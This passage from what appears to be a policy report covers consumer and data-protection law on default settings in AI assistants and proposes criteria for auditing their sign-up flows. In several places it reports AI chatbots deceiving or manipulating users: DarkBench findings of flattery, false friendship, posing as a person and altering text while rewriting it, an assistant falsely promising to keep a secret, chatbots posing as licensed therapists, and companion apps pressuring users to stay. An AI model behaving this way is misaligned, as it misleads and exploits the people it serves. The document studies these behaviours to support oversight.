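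People's own accounts are poor evidence about influence they may not have noticed. A 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions directly. About 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant's suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Those suggestions supplied arguments, unlike a neutral starter question, which probably has less effect on opinions. A starter such as "Why is social media bad for teenagers?" would be closer to what the experiment tested, because it assumes that social media is bad for them.

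## What the law requires of defaults and how it has been enforced

Neither EU nor US law forbids presets in general, but a preset can be lawful under one rule and unlawful under another. Most precedents concern cookies, shopping subscriptions and video games, because authorities have brought few cases about AI assistants.

### Consent and the pre-ticked box

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data. Consent, one of six such grounds, must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative act. *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists this definition among the EU rules that can already apply to dark patterns.

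The EU's Court of Justice applied the definition to a preset in October 2019. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery whose entry form included a pre-ticked box agreeing to advertising cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because nobody can tell whether the person agreed, failed to read the text or never saw the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't count either, since consent has to be specific to the cookies.

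CNIL, the French data protection authority, had reached a similar conclusion that January about setting up a phone. When people created a Google account on a new Android phone, the setting for personalized ads was behind a "More options" button and already ticked. CNIL fined Google €50 million, and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020. This case is the closest precedent to the composite sign-up.

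A training switch that is on by default therefore can't establish consent. Claude users who pressed the large "Accept" button in 2025 agreed to new terms, but by the court's reasoning, those who left the small training switch unchanged did not consent to training. The Decoder's claim that this pop-up broke European rules is sound if Anthropic relied on consent. If it relied on another legal ground, the default setting alone doesn't settle the question. Google's position on Gemini's memory is harder to defend, because Google names consent as its legal ground for a feature that is on by default.

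The GDPR also requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. If users can consent to training with one tap at sign-up but must go through several menus to withdraw, the provider probably doesn't meet this requirement. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, so it has little effect on models the provider has already trained.

People must also be able to refuse or withdraw consent without being penalized. If Google relied on consent to train on Gemini chats, it would have to explain why refusing through Keep Activity also means losing the calendar connection.

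In January 2022, France's data protection authority, CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites let visitors accept all cookies with one click but required several to refuse them. The following year, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, published guidelines on deceptive design in social media. The guidelines cover the life of an account from sign-up to deletion and describe patterns such as "deceptive snugness", in which the most data-invasive options are on by default and people tend to leave them on. The GDPR principles they interpret also apply to AI assistants, although the guidelines don't cover assistants specifically.

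### Legitimate interest and AI training

A provider can use people's data without asking for consent by relying on what the GDPR calls legitimate interests. It needs a lawful interest, such as improving its product, and the processing must be necessary for that interest. The provider must also weigh the interest against the rights of the people whose data it uses. If the interest prevails, the provider can process the data, though people have a right to object.

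The legal ground a company chooses determines whether a setting can be on by default. Consent requires opt-in, while legitimate interests allow opt-out, though the switch may look the same in both cases. OpenAI's European privacy policy relies on legitimate interests for training on chats, so "Improve the model for everyone" can start switched on in the EU despite the Planet49 judgment.

Weighing a company's interests against users' rights is difficult. In a 2023 case about Facebook's use of data for personalized advertising, the Court of Justice said a company might have a legitimate interest in improving its product, but doubted that this could outweigh users' rights when the processing was so extensive and users couldn't reasonably expect it. The EDPB was more accommodating in its December 2024 opinion on AI models, which the Irish authority had requested. It accepted that legitimate interests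 could justify training in some cases, and said regulators should consider what people reasonably expect and what safeguards the company offers, such as an unconditional opt-out.

In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop Meta training on German users' data. On a preliminary assessment, the court considered Meta's use of adults' public posts lawful, partly because people could object or make their posts private. By that reasoning, training on private chats should be harder to justify. Someone who asks an assistant about a divorce hasn't made the conversation public, and may only be able to keep it out of training by changing a setting they have never seen.

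Authorities have usually responded to AI training by demanding better notice and an easier way to opt out. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service a month later with clearer information and a form for objecting to training. Brazil's authority stopped Meta from training on users' posts in July 2024. It let Meta resume at the end of August under a plan to notify people and simplify the objection form, and neither authority required training to be off by default.

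Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026, so the decision carries little legal weight. The regulator also fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025, in part because Luka hadn't properly identified its legal basis for processing users' data.

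The Irish dispute over Grok, the assistant on the social network X, came closest to a court ruling on whether a training setting can be on by default. In July 2024, users discovered a setting, already on, that let X train Grok on their posts and their conversations with it. The Irish Data Protection Commission went to court within weeks. X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts from May 7 to August 1, 2024 to train Grok, and made that promise permanent in September. This ended the case without a ruling on the default. The Commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

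Sensitive data raises a more serious objection to opt-out training. The GDPR prohibits processing information about health, religion, sexuality and similar matters unless a narrow exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests do not qualify. In the 2023 Facebook case, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition covers a whole set of data if a company collects sensitive and ordinary information together without separating them.

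Chats are such a mixture, as the health details in ChatGPT's saved memories show. A provider could try to filter such material out, as Anthropic does for Claude's memory, but the filter would have to work very well. Taken strictly, the court's reasoning casts doubt on opt-out training with European users' chats in general. Regulators haven't applied it that strictly, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, with an unconditional right to object.

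### Data protection by default

Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data that each specific purpose requires. This limits how much data a company collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. The company chooses the purposes, however, which weakens the rule considerably. A provider hardly needs to keep a chat for 18 months to answer a question, but if it names training future models as a purpose, it can argue that it needs as many chats as it can get.

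The rule has been most effective in protecting children. In September 2023, the Irish commission fined TikTok €345 million, largely because accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds had been public by default in the second half of 2020. A pop-up at sign-up offered to make the account private, but a child who pressed "Skip" got a public one. The EDPB found that the pop-up's design was a separate breach of the duty to process data fairly. TikTok has challenged the decision.

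The UK's data protection authority investigated Snapchat's My AI, an assistant that users were given without asking for it. In October 2023 it provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to children before launching the feature. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap produced a fuller assessment. My AI could stay at the top of the chat list because the authority was concerned with how Snap had assessed and documented the risks of the default.

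### California's symmetry rule

Regulations under California's privacy law require "symmetry in choice", meaning that the path to a more protective option may not be longer, harder or slower than the path to a less protective one. Some of the regulations' examples would fit an assistant's sign-up well. Offering "Accept all" next to "More information" is not symmetrical, and neither is offering "Yes" next to "Ask me later", because the second button only postpones the question.

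In March 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency applied the rule to Honda. Visitors to Honda's website could allow all cookies in one step, but to refuse advertising cookies they had to turn off a switch and then confirm. Honda also asked people for more personal information than it needed to process their privacy requests. It agreed to pay $632,500, simplify the process and consult a specialist in interface design.

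Accepting the terms in Claude's 2025 pop-up took one tap with training on and two with training off, the same ratio as in Honda's cookie tool. Gemini's screen for connecting apps is more symmetrical, because "Connect all" and "Don't connect" each take one tap. Strictly speaking, no preset is symmetrical, since changing it takes more effort than keeping it. Two equal buttons with nothing preselected would satisfy the rule most clearly.

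It's unclear, though, whether the rule covers a training switch. It applies when a business asks for consent or handles a request under California's privacy law. Adults in the state can opt out of the sale of their data, but a company that trains its own models on chats isn't obviously selling anything. It does need consent to use data in ways people wouldn't reasonably expect. The legal question therefore depends on what users would expect, as does Susser and colleagues' reasoning.

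California's regulations treat intent differently from Susser and colleagues. An interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially impairing a user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", and the company's intention is relevant but not decisive. A designer who preselected a setting out of habit would not be exempt for that reason.

Private lawsuits may test other California laws. The plaintiff in *Thele v. Google*, a proposed class action filed in November 2025, alleges that Google turned on Gemini for Gmail, Chat and Meet users without asking them, in breach of a 1967 law on recording private communications. Google said that month, in response to similar reports, that it had not changed anyone's settings.

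### Deception and unfairness

The US has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on its power to stop deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

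A visible training switch would probably pass the unfairness test. Its harm is hard to measure, and people can avoid it, at least in principle, by turning the switch off with a tap. Research on defaults shows that many people don't change them, but the test depends on whether people could reasonably have avoided the harm.

The FTC treated a default as unfair in its case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Voice and text chat were on by default, which put children and teenagers in contact with strangers. According to the FTC, Epic's employees had urged it to make voice chat opt-in, but the company resisted and made the switch it eventually added hard to find. In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $275 million for violating children's privacy law and to turn voice and text chat off by default for children and teenagers.

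Epic also agreed to pay $245 million in refunds for purchases players made by accident. The FTC alleged that confusing button layouts meant players could be charged for pressing a single button when they were only trying to wake the game from sleep mode or look at an item. The order requires Epic to get players' clear agreement before charging them.

Amazon's September 2025 settlement over its Prime subscription was much larger. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed up millions of people without their real agreement and deliberately made it difficult to cancel. Cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It must now show a clear button for declining Prime, which can't be worded like "No, I don't want free shipping", and let people cancel by the same method they used to join.

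Automatic refunds went to customers who had joined through one of the disputed screens and used no more than three Prime benefits in any year. This was a practical way to identify people who probably hadn't wanted the subscription. A similar measure for an AI assistant's memory feature might identify users who never opened its settings and soon deleted what it had stored, though not using a control is weaker evidence than not using a paid service.

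The federal law on online subscriptions, which the FTC used against Amazon, applies only when a company charges money. A closer precedent for training on user data is the 2021 case against Everalbum, a photo storage company. Everalbum had told users that its app wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, the feature was on by default for most users, and for a time they couldn't turn it off. The company had also used some of the photos to develop its face recognition technology. It had to delete the models and algorithms built with users' photos.

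Everalbum's offence was that its default setting contradicted what it had promised users. If an assistant falsely tells a user that it will keep a secret, as Meta's did, that could also count as deception, even if the privacy policy is accurate. The FTC also warned AI companies in February 2024 that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of existing data could be unfair or deceptive. Anthropic publicly announced its 2025 change and applied it only to new and resumed chats, which avoids most of that problem.

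In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa, indefinitely by default and of failing to delete all the data when parents asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete some of the data and stop improving its products with information that people had asked it to delete.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (October 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A subpoena is not an accusation, and nothing public shows that the FTC is examining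 defaults, though a privacy policy may describe them.

### The Microsoft plan without Copilot

In October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its personal and family Microsoft 365 plans in Australia and raised their prices. The personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million existing subscribers whose plans renewed automatically.

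According to the ACCC, Microsoft told these customers that they could either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. They could also keep their old features at the old price by switching to a "Classic" plan, but they could find that plan only by starting to cancel.

The default mattered here because anyone who ignored the messages got the assistant and the higher bill. But the ACCC's complaint is about what Microsoft told people, and the regulator might have had no case if the messages had listed the Classic plan beside the other two options.

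Microsoft apologized in November 2025, told customers about the Classic plan and offered refunds to those who moved to it. The ACCC is seeking penalties and compensation in the Federal Court. The case doesn't seem to have reached judgment, so the claim that Microsoft misled anyone remains an allegation.

### Manipulative interfaces under the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act's introduction mentions defaults that are very hard to change, which suggests that EU lawmakers objected more to that difficulty than to defaults themselves.

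In December 2025, the European Commission issued the first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million, partly for breaching Article 25. X had sold its blue "verified" checkmark to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were, so users could easily trust an account for the wrong reason. X has appealed. The decision's reasoning might extend to a "recommended" label that reflects no real assessment, though the case did not concern a default.

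Two months earlier, an Amsterdam court ruled on a default in a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram users could switch to a feed that wasn't based on profiling, but the apps soon returned them to the profiled one. The court considered this a prohibited dark pattern and ordered Meta to make the user's choice last. Meta said it would appeal. Gemini's Personal Intelligence is similar, because users can switch it off only for the current chat.

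The ruling wouldn't necessarily apply to Gemini, because Article 25 of the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public. A private conversation with an assistant doesn't fit that description well. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold for the Act's strictest duties on search engines, but Article 25 doesn't cover search engines either. Article 25 also excludes practices already covered by the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices or by the GDPR, which covers the setting that controls whether a user's conversations are used for training.

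### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would close part of this gap. It would replace the 2005 directive, which the Commission describes as designed for a market that predated the attention economy and personalization. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to negotiate the proposal before it can become law. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a timetable under which all of it would bind companies by 2030 at the latest.

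Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but isn't limited to platforms. Article 10 would therefore cover the sign-up screens of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

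Because of the word "likely", an authority might not have to prove what a designer intended. "Distort" is harder to interpret because most defaults change what people choose, and one that protects privacy can have as strong an effect as one that doesn't. The article can't sensibly forbid every default that affects choices, so courts would need some idea of what people would have chosen without the preset.

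Annex I of the proposal also contains a blacklist of interface practices that would be unlawful in all circumstances. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Euronews, which saw the text before publication, counted ten such practices, including "pre-ticked add-ons" and nagging pop-ups. So at least one form of preselection appears to be on the list. But an add-on normally means an extra product, such as insurance added to a shopper's basket, and EU law already bans pre-ticked boxes for extra payments. Only a generous reading of the term would cover a free memory feature or a training switch. Whether those are lawful would more likely depend on the general ban in Article 10. The Commission could add other patterns to the blacklist without a new law.

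The ban on nagging could matter more for assistants. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes it as covering repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Gemini's recurring invitation to turn on Personal Intelligence might count as nagging if the user had refused it, but perhaps not if they had pressed "Not now".

The proposal would also make clear that consumer law can apply when no money changes hands. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision. A free assistant that pressures someone to keep chatting, as some companion apps do when a user says goodbye, could then be acting unfairly.

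Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Services would have to let people turn these features off, but could leave them on by default. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered requiring them to be off for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

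The earlier model of passive users illustrates how much the choice between an opt-out and an opt-in rule can matter. Suppose that 60% of people leave a feature as they find it, and half of the others want it. Then 80% of users would have the feature under an opt-out rule, compared with 20% under an opt-in rule. Both rules leave every user free to choose, so a legislator who cares only about freedom of choice has no reason to prefer one, even though the rule determines whether 60 in every 100 users have the feature.

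#### Penalties and AI agents

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in cases it handles itself. National authorities would keep a lower maximum in cross-border cases, set at no less than 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. The rules would apply 12 months after the law takes effect, which the blog considers short for a redesign of nearly every consumer website.

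The proposal also has rules for AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law, considers these rules especially important and says they should keep consumers in control of automated purchases. For an assistant, a crucial setting would be whether it asks before paying. An agent that bought things unless the user objected would combine the effects of a default and a subscription, and the user might not notice until the bill arrived.

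#### Support and objections

Consumer groups broadly welcomed the plan. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organizations, cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. BEUC had asked for more in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), including fairness by design and by default, and a requirement that companies prove compliance when consumers point to possible misconduct.

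Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights network EDRi, supports the blacklist but objects to the off switch in Article 17. She compares it to cookie banners, which left people to deal with confusing settings and then became an argument against privacy law. She also worries that companies could defend manipulating people by pointing out that they hadn't used the off switch. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had called for an explicit opt-in to features that reward people for spending time or money. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured opt-in, though people who answer consultations are not a typical sample.

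Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, defended the opt-out by saying that many adults enjoy such features, for example streaks for exercise or language lessons. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports that she wants the off switch to be "very visible". People who enjoy streaks could also turn them on themselves, so her argument supports offering the features more than it supports having them on by default. A stronger defence would be that people can't know whether they enjoy a feature before trying it, as the search experiment with Bing suggests. But that would justify a trial period, after which users are asked whether to keep the feature on.

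Article 29, one of the Act's less noticed provisions, may answer part of the criticism. Sibony and colleagues describe it as banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new digital rules. A company that complied with Article 17 but hid the off switch in a submenu could therefore still break the law.

The technology trade association CCIA Europe argues that the Digital Services Act and the GDPR already cover much of the same ground as the Digital Fairness Act, and that authorities have yet to enforce those two laws consistently (Peters, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, 2026). AI chatbots and agents would come under data protection, consumer and market surveillance bodies at once. Retailers' associations also want effective enforcement and no unnecessary new burdens on businesses that already comply, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness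 Act* (2026).

The overlap is real, as the training switch shows, but there are also gaps between the existing laws, and the limits of Article 25 are the clearest example. CCIA Europe makes a better point about nagging, which is that the ban on repeated prompts, as drafted, could also prohibit reminders to turn on two-factor authentication or review privacy settings. An exception for prompts that protect the user would solve this, as long as a company couldn't describe its own data collection as protection.

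### What redesigns have changed for users

The disputes over ChatGPT in Italy, Grok in Ireland, My AI in Britain, Alexa in the US and Copilot in Australia concerned AI assistants, as did the fine for Replika's maker. The cases involving Planet49, Honda, Epic, Everalbum, Amazon Prime and X's checkmark are precedents from other products. None of these cases produced a ruling that a memory or training setting in an AI assistant was unlawful because it was on by default.

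Little is known about whether the redesigns changed what people chose. The authorities announced the payments and the new requirements, but they did not publish how many people refused cookies on Honda's website before and after the change, how many Amazon customers used the new button to decline Prime, or how many young Fortnite players turned voice chat back on. Refunds compensate people for past choices, so they don't show how people chose after the redesigns.

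The best figure from these cases measures the effect of making cancellation harder, not easier. Business Insider reported in 2022 that Prime cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017, after Amazon introduced a longer cancellation process. If that process kept some people subscribed, removing it should let some of them leave, but the effect may not be the same size because many customers have since stopped trying to cancel. Apple's tracking prompt and the EU's browser choice screens are better evidence that a required redesign can change behaviour. Outside companies could count the results in both cases, whereas only the provider can count how many people turn off a training switch.

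## Criteria for auditing an onboarding flow

Regulators have mostly examined single screens, after many people had clicked through them. An audit could test the whole sign-up flow and repeat the test whenever the provider redesigns it. Existing methods are useful for parts of such an audit, but none measures what people would have chosen if no option had been preselected.

### What existing audits measure

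Sludge is friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want, such as a form with needless steps. The OECD's *Spotting the sludge* describes how the government of New South Wales, Australia, audits public services for it. Auditors list every action a person must take, estimate how long each one takes and score the experience. They also look for psychological burdens such as embarrassment or distrust. Changes that followed one audit raised the number of children attending key health checks by 24%. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* draws on sludge audits by 16 governments in 14 countries.

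*Dark patterns and sludge audits* (Mills, Whittle and colleagues, 2023) applies a simpler measure to 14 online services, dividing the number of clicks it takes to open an account by the number it takes to delete it. Eight of the 14 scored below 1, meaning that leaving took more clicks than joining. A second auditor repeated the audit seven months later and sometimes got very different counts. Deleting a Facebook account took 9 clicks in the first audit and 24 in the second, while Spotify took 19 and then 9. The sites may have changed in between, but both auditors also kept returning to the same pages while looking for the right one, as ordinary users might.

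Click counts can mislead even when auditors agree on them. eBay looked hard to leave because joining took 3 clicks and deleting an account took 11, but the gap was partly due to eBay waiting until later to ask for details such as an address. Amazon Prime was more balanced, with 4 clicks to join and 6 to cancel, but its cancellation pages emphasized what the customer would lose. Click counts also leave out any preset that never appears on screen, since it adds no clicks.

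Checklists make results easier to compare because every auditor looks for the same designs. The UK's Behavioural Insights Team used one for gambling websites. Baumeister, Park and colleagues, in *Patterns in the Dark*, compiled a directory of deceptive patterns for the Australian Treasury, focusing on consent to data sharing. Mills (2024), in *Deceptive choice architecture and behavioral audits*, warns that a checklist may miss designs that software tailors to each user. Ticking "preselected option" also records only that a preset exists, not how many people's choices it changed.

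Software can now do some of this checking. *ManipulationDetect* (Mills, Mills and Sunstein, 2025) describes a browser plug-in that sends screenshots to one of Google's Gemini models, along with descriptions of 40 design techniques. The plug-in scanned 60 popular UK commercial websites for about two pence a scan. Two scans of the same page usually produced similar overall risk scores, but typically only half of the techniques found in either scan appeared in both. Mills, Mills and Sunstein have not yet tested whether human auditors would find the same techniques. The models tested in *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and Khan, 2025), which are now old, scored between 65% and 90% at detecting manipulative text but were consistently weak on patterns that undermine autonomy.

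Benchmarks test what a chatbot writes. For *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), researchers put 660 prompts to 14 models and had three other language models judge the answers. They looked for six patterns:

- favouring the developer's own products
- building a false friendship to keep the user
- flattery
- posing as a person
- producing harmful content
- "sneaking", which means changing the sense of a text while rewriting it

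On average, the judges found the pattern being tested in 48% of answers. The rate was 79% for sneaking and 13% for flattery. The overall rate ranged from 30% to 61% between models.

Kran and colleagues wrote their prompts to provoke these patterns, so the 48% figure does not estimate how often users meet them. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier. A more lasting problem for an audit is that they tested the models without the private system prompts that companies add to their products, so an auditor has to run such tests inside the finished app.

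### Ten proposed criteria

The ten criteria in the table are a proposal, not an existing standard. They apply to every preset that affects a user's data, spending or persona. Thresholds marked "provisional" are based on judgement and should be replaced when better data is available.

| Criterion | Measure | Pass condition | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full inventory | Presets found in the product, compared with the provider's published list | The list gives every preset and its starting position by region, device and plan | Fresh accounts; configuration records |
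| 2. Equal effort | Taps, screens and seconds needed to accept and to refuse | Refusing takes no more taps than accepting; a preset with a justified direction may cost one extra tap on the same screen | Screen recordings by two auditors |
| 3. Justified direction | Share of passive users who would accept the feature if asked | At least two-thirds for a preset of "on" (provisional); otherwise active choice or "off" | Randomized trial with three arms |
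| 4. Comprehension | Share of new users who know, a day later, what is on and what it does | 90% correct on each yes-or-no question (provisional) | Survey of a random sample, checked against their settings |
| 5. Separate decisions | Combinations of memory, training and linking that a user can select | All eight | Fresh accounts |
| 6. No unrelated loss | Features that stop working after a refusal | Each lost feature needs the refused data or permission | Paired accounts; the provider's technical explanation |
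| 7. Full reversal | Data still in use after a user withdraws | One action stops future use and offers to delete what the provider holds, within 30 days (provisional); sign-up states what nobody can undo | Planted facts; deletion and training logs |
| 8. Lasting settings | Settings that change, and refused requests that return, over 12 months | No change without the user's agreement; one repeat of a refused request at most (provisional) | Long-running accounts; update records |
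| 9. Honest popularity claims | The claimed figure, recalculated among people who saw neither preset nor label | The claim is true, dated and relevant to the decision | Company counts; screenshots |
| 10. Open persona | Disclosure, taps needed to change the persona, and the effect on replies | Sign-up describes the persona; changing it takes two taps from a chat (provisional); simulated feelings appear only on request | Fresh accounts; scripted conversations |

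The equal-effort test considers the number of taps before colours because extra steps seem to matter more. In *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a browser extension showed people randomly chosen versions of cookie banners as they used the web. In a later version of the paper, Lin (2026) reports that moving "reject all" behind another click lowered rejections by 17.8 percentage points on websites the researchers assigned and 9.4 points during ordinary browsing. Putting "accept all" first raised acceptance by 3.8 points at most, and greying out options had little effect. The test allows one extra tap, which is the smallest allowance that permits any preset.

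The two-thirds threshold comes from comparing two mistakes. Let r be the share of passive users who would accept a feature if asked. Presetting it to "on" gives an unwanted feature to the remaining 1 − r, at a cost of u each. Presetting it to "off" withholds a wanted feature from r, at a cost of w each. "On" does less harm when rw is greater than (1 − r)u, which means

r > u / (u + w).

Memory should be on by default only if the share of users who want it exceeds a threshold. If unwanted storage and having to turn memory on later are equally bad, the threshold is one-half. If unwanted storage is twice as bad, it is two-thirds. Nobody has measured these harms for an assistant, so two-thirds is only a starting point. For model training, unwanted use is worse because the provider can't fully undo it, and a user loses almost nothing when their own chats stay out. The threshold then approaches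 100%, so the provider should ask users instead.

The comprehension test allows for guessing. If 80% of users know the answer to a yes-or-no question and the rest guess, about 90% will answer correctly. This standard is demanding compared with current practice. Lin found that 52% of participants believed closing a cookie banner meant rejecting cookies, but most US websites treat it as acceptance.

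Auditors should ask users about the settings rather than whether they felt steered. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dark patterns. Eighty percent never flagged a manipulative message. One kind of warning, shown as the pattern occurred, lowered the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 72% to 54%, but people who saw it were no better at flagging manipulative messages. A survey that asks "Did you feel manipulated?" could therefore miss both the chatbot's influence and a reduction in that influence.

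The test of separate decisions covers three settings, each of which can be on or off, giving eight combinations. A product fails if any combination is unavailable, such as having memory and linked mail while refusing training. Gemini, as Google has described it, fails because the switch that stops training also disconnects Gmail and Calendar. Losing those connections also counts as an unrelated loss. Mills proposes a related principle, that a company may force an action on users only if it can justify the action to a regulator on request.

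The 30-day limit for deletion is achievable, since OpenAI and Anthropic already give the same period for some deleted data. Repeating a refused request makes agreement more likely, so the limit is one repeat. Someone with a 10% chance of agreeing each time has a 19% chance of agreeing within two requests. The limit of two taps to change the persona is arbitrary, but it is meant to let a user who dislikes a reply act on it without leaving the conversation for long.

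Scripted conversations for the persona should cover more than DarkBench's six patterns. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), for example, includes a category for simulated authority, based partly on cases in which chatbots posed as licensed therapists or tax advisers and gave specific guidance.

### What outsiders can test

An outside auditor can start with new accounts. Four regions, three kinds of device and two plans make 24 combinations. Two auditors should each test every combination three ways: pressing "continue" throughout, refusing everything, and accepting memory while refusing training and linking. That makes 144 sign-ups, or about 24 hours of work at ten minutes each. Local testers are better than software that disguises an auditor's location, because a provider may also use the phone number, app store or payment card to decide which screens to show.

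Mills and colleagues tested only desktop computers in the UK, and they note that a new account may not show what a long-standing user sees. Auditors should therefore keep some accounts open for a year and record every setting before and after each update. They can also use these accounts to test deletion by telling the assistant an invented fact, such as a pet's unusual name, withdrawing permission, deleting the data and later asking about the pet. The product fails if the assistant repeats the name, but the provider may still hold the name even if the assistant doesn't repeat it.

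Companies also show experimental screens to small groups of users. If one new user in ten gets a different training screen, two fresh accounts will both miss it 81% of the time. An auditor would need 22 accounts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. For rare versions, the auditor needs the provider's own records of which screens it showed and to how many people.

### A trial with three arms

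The justified-direction test requires a trial that only a provider can run. The provider randomly assigns new users to start with a feature on, start with it off, or choose between two equally prominent buttons. The wording and position in the flow must be the same in all three arms, and the order of the two buttons should be randomized for each user. The provider records each person's setting at the end of sign-up and again after 30 and 90 days.

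Comparing only two presets would show how strong the default is, but not which preset is closer to what people would pick themselves. In the few studies Lemken found that also included an active-choice group, that group's results tended to be closer to those of the preset the designer didn't want. This pattern may not hold for AI assistants. The wording given to each group also matters. In a charity experiment in Indonesia that Lemken describes, tourists in the active-choice group filled in a blank amount, while the default groups saw a suggested donation, so the groups differed in more than the preset.

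A trial of the training switch has an ethical problem, because the "on" arm would collect data from people who might refuse if asked. The provider should keep that data separate from its training systems, ask everyone for a decision when the trial ends, and delete the chats of those who decline.

The choice of auditor also matters. Mills notes that consultancies that sell design advice have an incentive to find problems they can offer to fix. A provider testing itself has an incentive not to find any. The provider could carry out the random assignment, while the auditor writes the question and publishes the analysis plan beforehand, and both have access to the raw counts. Mills suggests that an audit could follow every substantial change to a design, which for AI assistants might mean several audits a year.

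### A worked audit of memory

In a hypothetical example, a provider runs this trial on its memory setting and finds that 94% of users keep memory on when it starts on, 22% turn it on when it starts off, and 58% accept it when they have to choose.

Under the earlier model of passive users, 94 − 22 = 72% of users are passive. Another 22% choose memory whatever the preset, and 6% refuse it. Under active choice, 58% accept. This includes the 22% who would have turned memory on anyway, so the other 36% are passive users and r = 36/72, or 50%.

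If memory is on by default, 94% of users have it but only 58% would have accepted it if asked, so 36% have a setting they would have declined. Turning memory off by default is no better by this count, because only 22% of users then have it and 36% lack a feature they would have accepted.

The 58% majority doesn't justify starting with memory on, because the preset determines the setting only for passive users, and they are evenly split. With 1,000 users in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for r would run from about 45% to 55%, well below two-thirds.

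These figures assume that everyone who would accept memory when asked also leaves it on when it is preset. Without that assumption, the share with an unwanted setting is between 36% and 42%, but the conclusion stays the same. The upper limit is 42% because that is the share of users who decline memory under active choice.

Asking people takes time. Lin found that people spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a plain cookie banner. If a memory question takes as long, asking a million users takes about 2,000 hours in total and spares 360,000 of them a setting they would have declined. That is about 20 seconds for each wrong setting avoided. Active choice is worthwhile here if avoiding a wrong memory setting is worth more than 20 seconds of users' time, which seems very likely.

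The same audit can cover the rest of a flow. The next table shows scores for the composite sign-up, in which the user presses "continue" seven times. Any findings missing from the earlier description are invented.

| Criterion | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full inventory | The help pages list memory, training and linking but leave out the persona | Fail |
| Equal effort | Keeping memory takes one tap; refusing it takes four, through the settings | Fail |
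| Justified direction | r is 50% for memory; the provider has no trial data for training | Fail |
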